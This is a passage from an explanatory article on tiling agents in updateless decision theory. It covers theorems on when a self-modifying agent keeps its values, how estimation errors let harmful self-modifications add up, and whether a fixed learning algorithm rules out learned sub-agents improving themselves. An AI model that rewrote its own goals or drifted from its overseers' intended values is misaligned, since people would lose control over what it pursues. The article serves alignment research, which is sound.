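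Dai's original version chooses a response to one observation at a time and treats its other responses as uncertain, which can lead to bad coordination. Suppose an agent must choose a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is wiped in between. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it chooses red. Such an agent would gain by modifying itself to choose green.

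The main theorem states that this version of UDT never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one, under five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification*: each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response isn't itself a modification.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: modifying itself has the same value as pretending to do so and then making the same later choice anyway.
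- *Faith in joint argmax*: if the agent is told only that its later choice will belong to the best pair of present and later actions, it expects at least the value of that pair.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair, with the present action restricted to ordinary ones.
- *Knowledge of its decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will follow its own rule, though it may not know which actions the rule will select.

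Suppose the water tank's controller could rewire itself today so that it will open a drain when the tank is nearly full, and it values this at 80. The fairness assumption implies that pretending to rewire itself and opening the drain later is also worth 80. This is one pair of an ordinary action now and an action later, so the best such pair is worth at least 80, say 90. Under faith in joint argmax, the controller expects at least 90 if it acts well now and its later choice belongs to the best pair. The last two assumptions imply that its own rule will make such a choice. An ordinary action is worth at least 90, so the controller has no reason to rewire itself.

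This agent relies on an expectation about how valuable its later choices will be, rather than a proof that its successor's conclusions are true. It never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it will later prove it, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. However, the agent's self-trust is mostly an assumption. Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and say this almost violates the Vingean principle.

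They also admit that the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to relax these limits but think some will remain for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time. The present theorem doesn't cover modifications that force further modifications, so it doesn't yet apply to a long chain of rewrites.

A computable version of the theorem would need beliefs like those of a logical inductor. But UDT acts on an agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated its beliefs unless it has a good reason not to, but they don't yet have a tiling theorem for one. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) records that Scott Garrabrant heard Demski speak about the theorems and suggested improving them by letting different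 instances of a UDT agent communicate. Demski then began to pursue the idea.

### Errors in predicting one's own choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens when the agent isn't so good at valuing its later choices. Suppose it may underestimate them by up to ε. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged, and the conclusion becomes

value of a modification ≤ value of the best ordinary action + ε

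The argument does not amplify the error, and errors in the coordination and self-knowledge assumptions add to it. If the three errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005, no modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than their sum, 0.035.

Such an error could lead the controller to accept a harmful modification. Suppose its later choices are worth 90, but it estimates 88. If it is offered a modification worth 89, it accepts, expecting to gain 1, but loses 1. A modification accepted because of this kind of error reduces value by at most ε.

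Losses can add up over many modifications. If the k-th modification loses at most εₖ of value, as measured by the original goal, then n modifications lose at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ. If every εₖ is 0.01, this limit reaches 100, the whole value of the future in the earlier examples, after 10,000 modifications. Adding the losses this way assumes that all the versions share a utility function and a way of estimating value. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open the case where a successor has its own system of beliefs.

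The errors should shrink as the agent learns. The proposed agent learns by a method from Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, in which the agent tests different recommendations and keeps track of how well they pay. Under further conditions, *Tiling Without Omniscience* argues that the average error per round then approaches zero. This isn't enough for a lasting guarantee, which needs the sum of the errors to be finite:

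| Error at the k-th modification | Average over a billion modifications | Total after a billion | Total over endless modifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/√k | 0.0000006 | 632 | No limit |
| 0.01/k | 0.0000000002 | 0.21 | No limit |
| 0.01/k² | 0.00000000002 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

In all three rows, the average approaches zero, but only the last has a finite total. An average can also be close to zero despite occasional large errors. If the agent makes an error of 1 at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the errors never stop, but only 30 of them occur in the first billion rounds, so the average is then about 0.00000003.

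Discounting can keep the total error small when measured from the first step, but measuring from the first step also hid the failure of version 918. At a γ of 0.99, a constant error of 0.01 per step adds up to only 1 by this measure.

An agent could instead wait longer between modifications. If its error after t rounds of learning were at most 1/√t, it could make its k-th modification at round k⁴. The errors would then be at most 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The agent would have to wait until round 10¹² for its thousandth modification and round 10³⁶ for its billionth. It would also need a limit on the error at each of those rounds, which a result about averages doesn't provide.

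One version of the argument requires the agent to keep exploring by trying every combination of ordinary present action and later action infinitely often, but ever more rarely. It doesn't have to try any irreversible self-modification, because fairness lets it test the equivalent ordinary actions instead. But if the agent loses at least some fixed amount of utility each time it tries one of those combinations, its total loss from exploration grows without limit. If a combination is catastrophic, trying it even once does unacceptable harm.

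Without exploration, the agent needs favourable conditions, such as a present action that is best whatever it chooses later, and a later choice that doesn't depend on the present one. A weaker condition, which the agent can check itself, allows the later choice to depend to some extent on the present one. The agent may then settle on a policy it doesn't want to change, even though a much better one exists.

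### Whether a fixed learning algorithm is enough

When Demski invited researchers to join his work on tiling, one reader questioned whether the work was necessary. A system could become very powerful through learning even if its outer learning algorithm never changed. Current deep learning is roughly like this, since a training procedure written by people adjusts the network. The reader thought it might be easier to show that such a system ends up with desirable properties than to solve the tiling problem for an agent that rewrites every part of itself.

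Demski asked how anyone would become confident that the system wasn't improving itself. If people don't understand the algorithm the system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also objected to reasoning only about what the learning process converges to, because any interesting system would take too long to converge.

The reader replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would imply that no part of it could start improving itself. Demski's point was that getting this guarantee is the hard part. The reader agreed that controlling the goals of learned systems is very difficult and doubted that people could work out how to do it within two decades.

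In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, a standard learning algorithm that changes its behaviour with experience doesn't modify itself, because one fixed policy already specifies how it will respond to every possible history. An outer algorithm can therefore stay the same while the system it trains comes to pursue new goals. Fixing the algorithm removes one source of change and gives engineers a stable object to study. To protect the system's values, they would also need a guarantee about what the algorithm produces at every stage of training.
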